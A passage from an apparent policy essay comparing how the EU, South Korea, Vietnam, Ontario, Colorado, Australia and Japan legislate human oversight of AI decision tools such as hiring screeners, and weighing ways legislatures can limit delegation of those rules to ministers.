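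| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 50 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 12 |
| Vietnam's AI law | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 at the earliest | 3 |
| Ontario's Act | 25 November 2024 | No date | 24 so far |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | 17 May 2024 | Never, because the state repealed it | None |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 8 |

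South Korea's ministry has suspended most fines until at least January 2027, and Vietnam's government has set later transition dates for some systems. Colorado's law gives applicants a right to human review but does not require anyone to supervise the tool. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of the Act, including those on AI, into force on 29 January 2025, but without regulations the AI sections do not require human oversight.

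The EU has the most detailed statutory duty in the table and one of the longest delays, but that delay is partly in delegated work. The original date would have meant a wait of 26 months, and much of the extra time came from standards that the legislators had left to others. The table therefore supports delegation less than it first appears to.

The table covers too few laws to isolate the effect of any one choice, and the jurisdictions differ in far more than drafting. The EU had to prepare authorities in 27 member states and covers many more systems, while South Korea's ministry had reduced its high-impact class to very few. The length of the wait also doesn't measure the quality of the eventual oversight.

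South Korea's Act had a fixed starting date, while Ontario's section on oversight has none. Lee (2026) recounts in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Korean ministry planned to release its draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published it only on 8 September. The government then issued the final decree one day before the Act took effect. The ministry was late, but the fixed date seems to have kept the rules from being delayed indefinitely.

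Companies bore some of the burden of that delay. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 South Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. A starting date works better if the rules must be published several months before it.

The date when duties begin also has to stay fixed. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave its final approval to the Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026, 34 days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Until then, a careful vendor had to prepare for a deadline it could reasonably expect to disappear.

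### Australia and Japan

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The fifth would have required organisations to enable human control or intervention to achieve meaningful human oversight. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, consulted on three ways to impose the guardrails: amending existing laws field by field, passing a framework act to change those laws together, or passing a single AI act. The government also published a voluntary standard with an almost identical list so companies could start early.

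Husic lost the ministry in May 2025. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law. It saw AI-specific regulation as a last resort and worried that such rules would hold back productivity. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that dropped the guardrails. The plan relies instead on existing laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, and on the regulators who already enforce them. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to study emerging risks and advise those regulators.

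Official guidance still recommends that Australian companies keep human control of AI. From 10 December 2026, amended privacy law will require many organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. An applicant may therefore be able to find out that a company uses such a program. Neither the guidance nor the amendment requires the company to have anyone oversee it.

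The Australian argument has some force, because discrimination law already covers a screening tool that marks women down for career breaks. But courts or regulators would have to read a duty of oversight into existing law for it to do what the fifth guardrail would have done.

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Park describes it as "soft law" that aims to promote AI through guidance and cooperation. The law requires companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved.

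Human oversight appears in separate business guidelines, which two ministries first issued in 2024. The guidelines suggest that companies consider involving human judgement at a suitable point, so that AI alone does not produce unfair results. A recruiter who reviews the tool's rejections would be following that advice, but an employer who ignored it would not be breaking the AI law.

The Japanese government chose this approach mainly because the country lagged behind others in developing and using AI. It also thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and it wanted to calm public worries without discouraging companies. The national AI plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025 kept the same approach. Japanese companies have long followed ministries' informal advice, so guidance may achieve more in Japan than elsewhere.

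The Australian and Japanese governments can revise their guidance as often as they like, but neither the Australian plan nor the Japanese law lets a minister impose a general duty of human oversight on companies. If the guidance failed, each government would need parliament to pass a new law. Ontario's unused power is more flexible in that respect, because its cabinet could act within weeks.

### Who should decide?

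Critics use the term "skeleton law" for an act that leaves almost all of its substance to ministers. The term is common in Britain, where two House of Lords committees published reports in November 2021 accusing governments of using such laws to move power from Parliament to ministers. Canada's AIDA and the AI sections of Ontario's law fit this description.

Part of the objection is that requiring human oversight is a political choice. If a company has to pay recruiters to read 360 files, it spends money so that applicants face a lower risk of an unfair rejection. Knowing a lot about machine learning does not settle how much to ask of the company for the applicants' benefit. Legislators who leave that choice to a minister also avoid having to defend it to voters.

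Defenders reply that officials can draw on experts and consult the people the rules will affect. According to the OECD's entry on Ontario's Act, enabling legislation provides "a durable foundation" while letting later requirements change with the technology. More than a thousand people and organisations helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, more than most parliamentary committees hear from, and they finished in nine months.

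But consultation favours those who can afford to take part. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that industry supplies most members of the European committee that writes the AI standards, and that academics and civil society groups often lack the money or don't know they can join. People affected by AI decisions, such as rejected job applicants, are also unlikely to attend standards meetings. As the code neared completion, critics complained that several American model companies had privileged access to the drafting.

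Parliaments aren't reliable protectors of applicants either. Colorado's legislature repealed its own risk-management duties after heavy lobbying, and the EU's legislators postponed theirs. The advantage of a statute is that changing it is a public decision, and voters can find out who made it. Officials' expertise is a good reason to let them decide how an email system should hold back rejections, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a rejected applicant is entitled to any human attention.

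### Devices that limit a delegation

A legislature can let officials work out the details and still limit their freedom to do nothing or to do the opposite of what it intended. There are several ways to do this, and governments have already tried most of them.

A statutory minimum sets out what the rules must contain. Colorado's 2026 Act requires a reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and to consider relevant primary evidence. The attorney general can add details but cannot remove these requirements. A minimum stays useful as AI changes if it describes what a person must be able to do rather than today's software.

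Colorado also requires its attorney general to adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, but a deadline alone can fail. The AI in Government Act, which became law in December 2020, gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance to federal agencies on using AI. The office issued its memorandum in March 2024, about two and a half years late. Agencies had no binding practices to follow in the meantime, and the budget office faced no consequences for the delay.

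Legislators can put more pressure on officials by including a default rule that applies automatically if the regulations aren't issued in time. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards in stages, and banned from landfill any listed waste the agency hadn't ruled on by May 1990. The agency finished its last set of standards that month. The threat of a ban gave waste companies good reason to want the standards on time.

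An AI law could similarly provide that, until the minister makes regulations, a trained recruiter must review every rejection that a screening tool proposes. Employers would then press the minister to act quickly, whereas a lenient default would give them a reason to stall. The legislature would need to limit a strict default to particular uses, because one suited to hiring could be useless or dangerous for a system that has to act in milliseconds. The EU's nearest equivalent is the Commission's power to write common specifications if the standards bodies fail, but these apply only if the Commission acts.

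In Britain, both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations that define meaningful human involvement in an automated decision. This gives legislators a second look, but they can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them, and the House of Commons very rarely rejects any. The approval requirement also does not make ministers propose regulations.

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law after a set time. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, and to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. Because of the Omnibus, Article 14 will have applied to recruitment tools for only 20 months by the 2029 deadline, and to AI in regulated products for only 12. To learn whether overseers catch errors, the Commission will need evidence from the first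 year or so of use. A clause requiring companies to report the results of sample checks, for example, would provide such evidence.
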